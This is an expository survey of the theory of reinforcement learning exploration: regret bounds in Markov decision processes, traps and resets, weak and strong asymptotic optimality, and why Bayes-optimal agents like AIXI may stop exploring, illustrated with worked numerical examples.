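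No algorithm can avoid some dependence on $D$. For any algorithm, any $S$ and $A$ of at least 10, any $D \ge 20\log_A S$ and any $T \ge DSA$, Jaksch and colleagues construct a process in which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. They build it from copies of a two-state process in which one state gives reward and the other gives none. The agent moves between the two states with probability $4/D$ per step, except that in one copy, a single action leads to the rewarding state slightly more often. Since moves are rare, the agent learns about them slowly, and it misses reward until it identifies the better action.

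### From a slow return to a trap

Take a good state that pays 1 per step and a bad state that pays 0. In the good state, one of two actions keeps the agent there and the other sends it to the bad state. In the bad state, both actions lead back with probability $1/D$ per step, so the return takes $D$ steps on average and the diameter is $D$. With $S = A = 2$ and $T$ = 1,000,000, and without constants and logarithms, the upper bound is $2D\sqrt{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 2828D$:

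| Diameter $D$ | Upper bound on regret | Per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,284 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 282,843 | 0.28 |
| 354 | 1,001,263 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 28,284,271 | 28.28 |

An agent can lose at most 1 per step, so over a million steps the bound is vacuous once $D$ exceeds about 354. In general, it becomes informative only after about $8D^2$ steps. Both figures understate the bound because they omit the constant 34 and the logarithm. With these restored and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound over a million steps is below one million only for diameters up to about 2.5.

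In this process, a sensible agent would lose only about $D$ units, because it needs one visit to the bad state to learn which action to avoid. The bound is much larger because it covers every two-state process of that diameter, including ones with noisy rewards and nearly equal actions. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) tightens the bound to order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. For two states this is $2828\sqrt{D}$, which stays below one million until $D$ reaches 125,000.

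Even the sharper bound fails as $D$ tends to infinity, because the probability of leaving the bad state tends to 0 and the state becomes a trap. A large finite $D$ can also make the state effectively permanent within a run. If $D$ is ten million, an agent that enters the state has a 90% chance of still being there a million steps later.

The lower bound leads to the same conclusion without a trap. Setting $D = T/(SA)$ turns $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ into $0.015T$. So for any algorithm and any sufficiently long run, there is a communicating process, with a way back from every state, in which the algorithm's expected loss averages at least 0.015 units of reward per step. UCRL2 has sublinear regret in any fixed communicating process, but no algorithm has a sublinear bound that holds for all diameters at once.

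For a fixed process, the regret can eventually grow much more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound for UCRL2 that grows like $D^2S^2A\log(T)/g$, where $g$ is the difference in average reward between the best and second-best policies. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that the smallest possible factor in front of $\log T$ is at most $16SAD^3/g^2$ in every communicating process with rewards of 0 or 1. It leaves open whether the dependence on $D$ can be improved to $D^2/g$.

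### REGAL and one-way transitions

A process can have infinite diameter without containing a trap. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and the agent moves from it to state 2 with probability 0.01 per step whatever it does. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent stays there forever. The agent can never return to state 1, so $D$ is infinite, but it has no reason to go back. This process, adapted from an example by Bartlett and Tewari, is weakly communicating.

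Some regret bounds replace the diameter with a quantity based on the *bias* $h^*(s)$, which measures the total reward an agent gains or loses by starting in $s$, relative to the long-run average. In the example, an agent starting in state 1 misses 0.1 per step for 100 steps on average, so the bias of state 1 is 10 lower than that of state 2. The difference between the highest and lowest bias is the *span*, $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$. It is never larger than the diameter, and here it is 10 although $D$ is infinite.

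REGAL, their algorithm, keeps UCRL2's confidence sets but tempers its optimism. It looks for the process $M$ that maximizes

$$\rho^*(M) - C\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*(M)),$$

so a process with a high average reward loses points if total reward in it depends heavily on the starting state. For suitable values of $C$, the regret is of order $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)\,S\sqrt{AT}$ in any weakly communicating process. Unfortunately, choosing those values requires knowing how often the agent will visit each state in the coming episode. A practical variant needs only an upper bound on the span, which then takes the span's place in the regret bound. Another variant was meant to do without that knowledge, but Fruit and his co-authors later reported a major flaw in its proof.

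Bartlett and Tewari also claimed a lower bound, arguing that some process forces every algorithm to incur regret of order $D_{\text{ow}}\sqrt{SAT}$, where the one-way diameter $D_{\text{ow}}$ is the longest expected travel time to the state with the highest bias. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard techniques do not prove this and that the result should count as a conjecture. They suspect double counting, because a bad decision may lose the agent $D_{\text{ow}}$ units of reward over the many steps that follow, and the proof sketch counts the full amount again at each step. They did not refute the claim, but they conjecture that it is false and that some algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$, which would match the lower bound proved for UCRL2's setting.

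### Resetting the agent

Many papers avoid the question of connectivity by dividing the agent's interaction with the environment into episodes of fixed length. After each episode, the environment returns to a starting state or to one drawn from a fixed distribution. Osband and Van Roy point out that this is a special case of an ordinary Markov decision process if the state includes the position within the episode. UCRL2's planning periods, by contrast, do not reset the environment.

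Suppose that the heaven-and-hell environment restarts every 100 steps. An agent that chooses wrongly in the first episode loses 100 units of reward, sees that the reward is 0, and chooses correctly in every later episode. Its regret over a million steps is 100, compared with a million without the restarts. The agent is no more cautious than before, and its regret is lower only because the assumed restarts make every mistake temporary.

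The assumption that the environment can be reset to its starting state holds for a video game or a simulated robot. Outside a simulation, somebody has to be able to restore that state, which includes repairing whatever the agent has broken. Resets also change what counts as a good policy, because a policy can maximize reward over 100 steps while causing damage that only shows at step 101.

### States the agent may never reach

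UCRL2 can perform badly even in an environment without traps. If the designer's list of states includes one that the agent cannot reach, UCRL2 optimistically assigns it the maximum reward and a small probability of being reached. The agent then keeps trying to reach it, and its regret grows linearly. In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric show that such states are common. In a standard taxi simulation, for example, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable from any starting position.

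If the agent has taken an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step $t$ without reaching a new state, the TUCRL algorithm sets the probability of reaching one that way to zero. With 500 states, 6 actions and a million steps, the threshold is about 18 tries. Since the threshold rises with $t$, the agent later reconsiders the routes it has ruled out. TUCRL's regret is of order $D_C\sqrt{\Gamma_C S_C AT}$, plus a term for an early learning phase. The subscript $C$ restricts each quantity to the communicating part of the process. In the taxi simulation, UCRL's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned.

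In their abstract, Fruit and colleagues claim efficient learning "in any finite Markov Decision Process", but their theorem requires the agent to start inside a communicating set of states. For multichain processes, they explain that the agent must be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The process may therefore contain traps only in states the agent can never reach. Episodic tasks with resets satisfy the return condition automatically.

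Uncertainty about whether a state is reachable can itself increase regret. Fruit and colleagues consider an agent in state $x$ with a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 and a search action that gives no reward but leads to state $y$ with unknown probability $q$. Reaching $y$ makes an average reward of 1 possible, but if $q$ is 0, every search loses half a unit. An agent with logarithmic regret in the case $q = 0$ can make only about $\ln T$ searches in $T$ steps, or 14 in a million. If $q$ is 0.001, those 14 searches have a 1.4% chance of finding $y$, and an agent that misses it loses about 500,000 units. With $\sqrt{T} = 1{,}000$ searches, the chance is 63%, but the agent loses 500 units if $q$ is 0. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have logarithmic regret when $q = 0$ and also learn within a time polynomial in $1/q$ when $q$ is positive. TUCRL learns faster but has regret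 of order $\sqrt{T}$. This tradeoff seems better for an agent with a finite life.

### General processes and simulators

Recent regret bounds still rely on connectivity. The 2025 result on the factor in front of $\log T$ assumes a communicating process, and *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) assumes a unichain one. For general processes, Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, call low regret "trivially impossible". *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies learning in such processes using hierarchical decomposition. The heaven-and-hell argument still rules out sublinear regret for any method if traps may come without warning.

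Zurek and Chen study a different task, in which the learner can query a simulator with any state and action and get back a random next state. The goal is to find a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every state, using as few queries as possible. In a weakly communicating process, about $SA\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*)/\varepsilon^2$ queries are enough.

In a general process, the span no longer measures the difficulty. One of their examples has three states. In state 1, a tempting action pays 1 per step but leads, with a small probability, say 1/1000, to state 3, where the reward is 0 forever. The alternative leads to state 2, which pays 0.5 forever. The best long-run averages from the three states are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The span is 0 because bias measures gains and losses relative to the best average from each state, so it leaves out the permanent loss of falling into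 state 3. Yet the learner needs about 1,000 samples of the tempting action to see one fall.

They therefore add a parameter $B$, the longest expected time, over all policies and starting states, before the process settles into states it keeps revisiting. In the example, $B$ is 1,000. They prove that about $SA(B + \mathrm{sp}(h^*))/\varepsilon^2$ queries suffice for any finite process, and that the dependence on $B$ is unavoidable. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound in the example is roughly 600,000 queries, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

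Discounting can lead even an agent that knows the process perfectly to risk the same trap. With discount factor 0.99, always taking the tempting action has value 0.91, against 0.5 for the alternative, because the fall usually comes after the steps that carry most of the discounted weight. With 0.9999, the tempting action is worth 0.09. The agent's preference switches when $1/(1-\gamma)$ reaches 1,001, about the expected time until the fall.

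In the simulator, a fall into state 3 uses one query, and the learner can then query state 1 again. An agent in the process itself would observe the same transition once and receive nothing afterwards. But the simulator has to reproduce that one-in-a-thousand transition correctly, so whoever builds it must already have reliable information about the trap.

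## 2011: weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Regret bounds for Markov decision processes assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Lattimore and Hutter made neither assumption, because they wanted a theory of agents that start with no knowledge and eventually learn to play chess, drive or mow lawns as well as anyone could. They considered all *deterministic computable* environments, in which a computer program calculates the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. They were willing to suppose that the laws of physics are computable, in which case a class of computable environments is about as large as anyone needs. They left out chance events to keep the proofs manageable.

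Both heaven-and-hell environments belong to this class, so no agent can have sublinear regret in every environment it contains. Lattimore and Hutter therefore compared the agent with the best policy available from the history the agent has reached, rather than with the best policy run from the first step, which is the comparison used in regret.

### Two definitions

Let $h_{<t}$ be the history that policy $\pi$ has produced in environment $\mu$ before step $t$. The *gap* at step $t$ is the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value from that history. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class $\mathcal{M}$ if the gap disappears in every environment of the class:

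$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty, \text{ for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap disappears:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty, \text{ for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

If the policy or the environment involves chance, the convergence must hold with probability 1. Every strongly optimal policy is also weakly optimal. (A third version, which appeared in 2016, requires the *expected* gap to tend to zero.)

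The weak criterion lets the agent keep making serious errors forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them goes to zero. Lattimore and Hutter believed that an agent has to make such errors to learn its environment. They admitted that the definition looks somewhat arbitrary, since one could instead require fewer than $\log n$ errors in $n$ steps. They chose the most lenient version they considered meaningful, but it turned out to be too strict for some discount functions.

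A bandit used by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, shows the difference between weak and strong asymptotic optimality. The good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the bad arm with probability 1/3. Suppose an agent uses geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$ and pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each of these steps its value is about 0.033 below the optimum, because the current step carries a tenth of the discount weight and the bad arm's expected reward is 1/3 lower. The gap keeps returning to 0.033, so the agent is not strongly optimal. But each bad pull adds at most 1/3 to the sum of all the gaps, and there are only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps. The average gap over those steps is below 0.00001, and it tends to zero as the number of steps grows, so the agent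 is weakly optimal.

Suppose the agent instead pulls the bad arm at random, with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It makes about 14 bad pulls in a million steps and never stops making them. It is still strongly optimal, because the value at step $t$ is an average over the agent's own future random choices, so the gap is at most $1/(3t)$.

### The agent's own history

The discounted form of Hutter's self-optimizing property resembles strong asymptotic optimality. It is considerably stronger as Lattimore and Hutter read it, because the gap must disappear on *every* infinite history, including those the policy would never produce.

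For example, suppose a bandit has a familiar arm that always pays 0.5 and another arm that pays either always 0 or always 1. A policy that tries the other arm once and then keeps to the better one has no gap from step 2 on, so it is strongly optimal. This changes if the same policy is given a history in which somebody else has pulled only the familiar arm. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the other arm loses 0.05 of value if that arm pays 0, and putting off the trial loses at least 0.05 if it pays 1. The history never shows what the other arm pays, so the agent faces the same choice at every step, and the gap cannot tend to zero in both environments. The problem goes away if the effective horizon grows, because the reward lost in a single trial becomes a negligible part of the value.

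Hutter had proved that if any policy is self-optimizing, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. No such result holds for weak asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter point out that their weakly optimal policy "must be allowed to choose its actions itself". Laurent Orseau had shown in 2010 that AIXI fails even the weak criterion in the class of computable environments.

### Optimal in hell

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged a serious drawback of the new criterion when they introduced it. An agent that actively enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because no policy does better from there. They thought this was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

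In the heaven-and-hell pair, a policy that chooses $a$ in $\nu_b$, the environment where $a$ leads to hell, has value 0 at step 1, while the optimal value is 1. From step 2 on, both values are 0, so the gap is zero and the average gap after $n$ steps is $1/n$. The regret after $m$ steps is $m$, the largest possible. Actions after the first don't affect reward, so the gap is zero from step 2 on for any policy in either environment. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal on this pair, even though none has sublinear regret in both environments.

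The one-way door between the rooms that pay 1 and 0.3 gives less extreme numbers. The agent again goes through it at step 10, and it discounts with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Step | Optimal value from here | Agent's value | Gap | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 693.7 |

The gaps total 4.6 over the agent's whole life, all from the ten steps up to and including the mistake. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and Leike and colleagues recommend taking it with "a grain of salt".

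An agent can also be weakly optimal while forever missing an opportunity to earn more reward. Suppose that an agent receives 0.5 per step and that a door to heaven opens for a single step at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that never goes through has a gap of 0.5 whenever the door is open, but a few hundred steps earlier the gap is close to zero because rewards that far ahead are heavily discounted. Each opening adds at most 50 to the sum of the gaps, so the average gap over a million steps is below 0.001. The agent is weakly optimal, but after a million steps it has received about 500,000 less reward than an agent that went through at step 2.

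Strong asymptotic optimality isn't always easier to achieve than sublinear regret. An agent that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has logarithmic regret but isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

### A reward behind a long run of bad moves

Strong asymptotic optimality doesn't penalize an agent for having fallen into a trap, but no deterministic policy can achieve it in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. This is the first of three impossibility results for that class in Theorem 8 of Lattimore and Hutter, who define a policy as a function that gives a definite action after each history.

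The agent has two actions, up and down. In the environment $\mu$, up gives reward 1/2 and down gives reward 0, so the best policy always plays up and has value 1/2. Suppose a policy $\pi$ is strongly optimal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight. If $\pi$ is about to play down 29 times in a row, it gets no reward in those steps and at most 1/2 per step afterwards, so its value is at most 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the optimum. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely many times, so there is a step $T$ after which $\pi$ never plays down 29 times in a row.

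Lattimore and Hutter then construct a second environment $\nu$. It is identical to $\mu$ except that, after step $T$, the 29th consecutive down earns a reward of 1, as does every later down. The policy $\pi$ never plays down 29 times in a row after $T$, so it receives the same rewards in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and, being deterministic, takes the same actions. Its value stays at 1/2 or below. An agent that starts playing down at any time after $T$ and continues receives nothing for 28 steps and 1 at every later step, which gives a value of $0.99^{28} \approx 0.75$. The gap between the optimal value and that of $\pi$ in $\nu$ is therefore at least 1/4 at every step after $T$, so $\pi$ is not strongly optimal.

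The argument doesn't require $\pi$ to be computable. The environment $\nu$ depends on the policy only through the number $T$, and some program contains the right value of $T$ even if nobody can find that value. But the program must also calculate how long a run has to be, so the discount function must be computable. Lattimore and Hutter expect strongly optimal policies to exist for some incomputable discount functions, but only pathological ones.

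This failure is not caused by a trap, since in $\nu$ the better reward is always at most 28 bad moves away. An agent could find it by occasionally playing down 29 times in a row. If it starts these tests at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, it runs 15 in a million steps. Each test loses 14.5 units of reward if the true environment is $\mu$, so the average loss is about 0.0002 per step. Such an agent does well by the weak criterion and has sublinear regret in all these environments. It fails the strong criterion only because its value drops by 1/8 at the start of every test. A deterministic agent that is strongly optimal has to stop testing, after which the environment can change without the agent finding out.

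### An environment built against one program

The second result is that no *computable* policy is even weakly optimal, whatever the discount function. For any computable policy $\pi$, there is an environment that runs $\pi$'s program on the current history and gives reward 0 if the agent takes the action the program returns, and 1 otherwise. This environment is deterministic, and it is computable because $\pi$ is. The policy receives 0 at every step when it could have received 1, so the gap is always 1.

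Lattimore and Hutter present this as an old idea. The same idea shows that every deterministic predictor fails on some sequence. Again no mistake is permanent, because the agent would receive a reward of 1 at any step where it departed from its program. We can infer little from the result about how a given program performs in most environments, because each program fails in an environment that contains a copy of it. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is so adversarial in general, but they see a possible difficulty if the environment is itself a learning agent, since the two could then drive each other to ever greater complexity.

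They also leave open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they think it unlikely. A small change to the environment seems to rule this out. If a program can calculate the policy's action probabilities to any desired accuracy, the environment can give reward 1 for an action that the policy takes with probability at most 0.6 and reward 0 for the other. (One of the two actions always has probability 1/2 or less, and the margin allows for rounding.) The policy's expected reward is then at most 0.6 per step, when 1 is available, so its gap never falls below 0.4.

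### Agents that look too far ahead

The third result concerns an agent whose effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. With discount weights

$$\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)},$$

the weight remaining from step $t$ on is exactly $1/t$, so the steps from $t$ to $2t-1$ carry half of it. At step 1,000, the next thousand steps matter as much to the agent as all the later ones together. At step one million, the same is true of the next million. For this discount function, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not.

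The construction again uses up and down, which pay 1/2 and 1/4 in $\mu$. Suppose an agent plays down from step 1,000 to step 2,000. At each of the first 500 steps of this run, at least a quarter of the remaining weight falls on the rest of the run, so the gap is at least 1/16. The average gap over the first 2,000 steps is therefore at least 1/64. A run from one million to two million gives the same bound, because the run and the agent's past are both a thousand times longer. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many runs like these, which double the number of steps taken so far.

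In the second environment, every down earns a reward of 1 once the agent has made a doubling run that starts after the policy's last one. The policy never makes such a run, so its value stays at 1/2 or below. An agent that plays down from step $t$ on receives 1/4 for the first half of the remaining weight and 1 for the second half, for a total value of 5/8. The gap stays at 1/8 or more, so its average cannot tend to zero.

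With geometric discounting, a test takes 29 steps at any age, but here it takes as long as the agent has already lived. Ryabko and Hutter's two-button example had the same structure without any discounting. Leike reports a more general version that Lattimore proved in 2013: a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal for computable environments only if its effective horizon becomes negligible relative to its age.

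A growing horizon helped in Hutter's theorem on ergodic Markov decision processes because the agent can explore such a process in a fixed number of steps. No fixed number is enough for the class of all computable environments, where the better reward can always lie at the end of a run as long as the horizon. An agent that cares about the distant future therefore has to explore correspondingly far.

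### Random bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment with probability 1 (Theorem 11). The policy starts from a list $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3, \dots$ of all these environments and works as follows.

1. At each step, the agent takes as its model the first environment on the list that is consistent with the whole history.
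2. At step $n$, it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$. A burst lasts for about $\log n$ steps, and during it the agent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin.
3. At all other times, it acts optimally for its current model.

With natural logarithms, the agent starts about 14 bursts in the first million steps and explores for about 100 steps. In the first billion, it starts about 21 bursts and explores for about 230 steps. Exploration continues forever, but the share of time the agent spends on it approaches zero.

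The model changes only finitely many times, as in Ryabko and Hutter's policy for deterministic environments, because the true environment $\mu$ is on the list and no history can contradict it. The agent therefore eventually settles on a model $\nu$, which may differ from $\mu$ but agrees with everything the agent ever observes.

If acting optimally for $\nu$ is a bad policy in $\mu$, so that the average gap does not tend to zero, then the gap exceeds some fixed amount at a substantial share of steps. At any such step, some sequence of $h$ actions has an outcome in $\mu$ that contradicts $\nu$. Otherwise, $\mu$ and $\nu$ would give the same percepts for the best actions in each of them, the two optimal policies would have almost the same value in $\mu$, and the gap would be small. With geometric discounting, $h$ depends on the size of the gap but not on the agent's age.

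The agent starts infinitely many bursts at steps with a large gap, because the probabilities $1/n$ add up to infinity over such a large set of steps. The bursts eventually last longer than $h$ steps, and each one then has a probability of at least roughly $2^{-h}$ of trying the sequence that exposes the error. With infinitely many such chances, one succeeds with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that $\nu$ agrees with every observation. So the average gap of the policy that is optimal for $\nu$ tends to zero. The agent departs from this policy only during the bursts, which are too rare to affect the average.

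Unlike Ryabko and Hutter's policy, this one doesn't need to assume that mistakes can be repaired, because its optimality criterion is weaker. The probability of starting a burst at step 1 is 1, so the agent chooses between heaven and hell at random, with equal probability. It enters hell in half of all runs, but it satisfies the criterion in every run.

The theorem also does not indicate how long learning takes, and the proof suggests that it takes extremely long. With $\gamma = 0.5$, about seven steps carry 99% of the discount weight. If only one sequence of seven actions exposes the agent's error, a burst finds that sequence with probability 1/128, so the agent needs 128 long enough bursts on average. Since the number of bursts grows only like the logarithm of time, this takes more than $10^{58}$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the corresponding sequence has 459 actions, and bursts do not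 reach that length until around step $10^{199}$. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

### Why single random steps are not enough

A simpler agent would take one random action with probability $1/n$ at step $n$ and then go back to acting on its model. This works in a bandit, where a single pull is enough to test an arm, but it fails when the agent must take two unusual actions in a row to discover something.

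Suppose that up gives a reward of 1/2, down gives 0, and after step 1,000 two consecutive downs unlock a reward of 1. The agent models down as worthless, so it plays down only when it explores. It explores at both step $n$ and step $n+1$ with probability $1/(n(n+1))$. These probabilities sum to 1/1,000 over all steps from 1,000 on, so the agent has at least a 99.9% chance of never finding the better reward. If the reward requires more than two consecutive downs, the agent is even less likely to find it.

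In contrast, the bursts provide unbroken runs of every length, again and again. An agent could get such runs by chance if it took single random actions at a slowly falling rate such as $1/\ln n$, but it would then explore at about 79,000 of the first million steps instead of about 100. Leike states the general requirement that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often for an entire effective horizon. It can never stop exploring, because the better reward may become available only later. It must also explore for that long at a time, because shorter experiments can leave it unable to tell the good environment from the ordinary one.

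The length of the bursts must therefore match the horizon. Lattimore and Hutter expected their proof to extend to horizons that grow no faster than $\log t$, with correspondingly longer bursts. They also considered dropping discounting and allowing only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. All their impossibility results carry over to that setting, but the positive result does not.

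### What depends on determinism

The proof against strong optimality depends on the policy having a last long run of downs. A deterministic policy has one, but a randomized policy can keep a small and shrinking chance of making such a run at any time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this kind of randomization to construct a strongly optimal agent. Leike stresses that the result on linearly growing horizons also holds only for deterministic policies. The result on computable policies also applies to randomized policies if a program can calculate their action probabilities.

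The agent in the positive theorem uses coin tosses to decide when and how to explore. Lattimore and Hutter explain that it can instead read its exploration times and actions from two fixed infinite sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. The policy is then deterministic and still weakly optimal. Both versions are incomputable because no program can list exactly the deterministic computable environments, and the deterministic version also needs sequences that no program can generate. For a smaller class that a program can list, such as finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers can run the coin-tossing version.

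The assumption that the *environments* are deterministic matters more for the agent's design, because a single wrong prediction is enough to eliminate a deterministic model. In *AIXIJS*, a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, Aslanides (2016) implemented an agent that follows the simplest consistent environment and credited it to Lattimore and Hutter. In a deterministic grid with a hidden reward dispenser, the agent searched the tiles in a fixed order. It failed in a stochastic class, probably because noise leaves almost every model consistent with almost every history. If a dispenser pays out with probability 0.75 at each step, ten steps without a reward have a probability of about one in a million if the agent has found it. The agent still stays where it is, because this evidence is overwhelming but does not contradict the hypothesis that the dispenser is there.

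Lattimore and Hutter believed they could extend their theorem to stochastic environments with an approach like Ryabko and Hutter's, which handles noise, though they expected the analysis to be messy.

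## 2010 to 2015: Bayes-optimal agents that stop exploring

Lattimore and Hutter built random bursts of exploration into their agent, but a Bayes-optimal agent has no separate rule for exploration. It tries an unfamiliar action only if the expected benefit, including the value of what it may learn, exceeds the expected loss. Hutter's AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments, gives each environment $\nu$ a prior weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

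Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010), and his result covers every prior fixed in advance, not only AIXI's. Orseau published another version of the result in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), and Leike gives a short proof of that version.

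### Why exploration stops

The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1 if the true environment is in the agent's class. This result covers only the actions the agent takes, so the agent may remain wrong forever about the value of actions it avoids.

In Leike's environment $\mu$, a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 per step, and an exploratory action starts an excursion without reward. An excursion that starts at step $t$ uses up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight, so the agent's true value at the start of the excursion is at most $1/t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the excursion lasts 688 steps if it starts at $t = 1{,}000$ and 1,375 steps if it starts at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

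Suppose the agent keeps making excursions forever. Its estimated value at the start of each one must then tend to zero, as the true value does. But $\mu$ is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. Since the familiar action is worth 1/2 in $\mu$, the agent can always expect at least $w(\mu)/2$ by sticking to it. If $w(\mu) = 0.01$, this is 0.005, which is more than the true value of any excursion after step 200. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore stops making excursions after some step $t_0$, once its estimates are accurate enough.

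A second environment is identical to $\mu$ up to step $t_0$, after which the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never takes this action again, so it notices no change and keeps receiving 1/2. Its value is 1/2 below the optimal value at every later step, so the average gap cannot tend to zero either. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". No trap blocks the higher reward, and trying the action once at any time after $t_0$ would reveal it.

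### One failed try too many

Cohen and colleagues show the same effect in an example small enough to calculate. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown time $i$ and 1 from then on, or it pays 0 forever. The agent counts time from 0 and uses a discount factor of 0.9. It gives prior weight 1/2 to the model $\nu_\infty$, in which action 1 never pays, and

$$w(\nu_i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)} \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

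to the model in which it pays from time $i$ on. These weights add up to the other half, and $\nu_0$ alone has weight 1/4.

An agent that always takes action 0 has value 0.5. Suppose that it instead tries action 1 at time 0, keeps to it if it pays, and otherwise takes action 0 forever. With probability 1/4 it receives 1 at every step. With probability 3/4 it loses the first step, which carries a tenth of the discount weight, and then receives 1/2 per step. The expected value is

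$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early in its life.

Now suppose that it takes action 1 at time 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every $\nu_i$ with $i \le 100$. The remaining models in which action 1 eventually pays have a total prior weight of $1/204$, so the posterior weight of $\nu_\infty$ is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/204} = \frac{102}{103}.$$

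Another try at any later time is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

even on the generous assumption that action 1 pays at once in all the models other than $\nu_\infty$. Taking action 0 forever is worth 0.5. Since action 0 reveals nothing about action 1, this comparison never changes, and the agent never tries action 1 again.

The agent can reach this point much earlier than time 100. After a failed try at time $k$, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward is $1/(k+3)$. By the same bound, another try can be worthwhile only if this probability exceeds 1/11, so the agent doesn't try again after a failure at time 9 or later. A more patient agent explores for longer but still stops. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 1/101, and any failure from time 99 on ends exploration.

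If the true model is $\nu_{200}$, the agent misses half a unit of reward at every step from time 200 on. By its own estimates it was right to stop, because with another try it would have given up a tenth of its value for a less than 1% chance of doubling it.

### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem applies to any prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight, so choosing a different prior of this kind does not prevent AIXI's failure, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes the failure to the choice of prior. A bad prior can make the failure much worse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct priors that can stop an agent from taking even one exploratory action.

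They start with any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and any mixture $\xi$ over the computable environments. From these they build an environment $\nu$ that produces the same percepts as $\xi$, with the same probabilities, for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. After the first departure from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever. The *dogmatic prior* corresponds to the new mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac12 \nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\, \xi,$$

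where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. (The weights may add up to less than 1, because only their ratio affects the agent's choices.) Every computable environment still has a positive weight, as the definition of a universal prior requires.

While the agent follows $\pi$, both components of the mixture make identical predictions. No observation can therefore shift weight from one to the other, and their relative weights remain $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A departure from $\pi$ is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ after history $h$ has the same value, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, in both components. Whenever

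$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon,$$

following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice.

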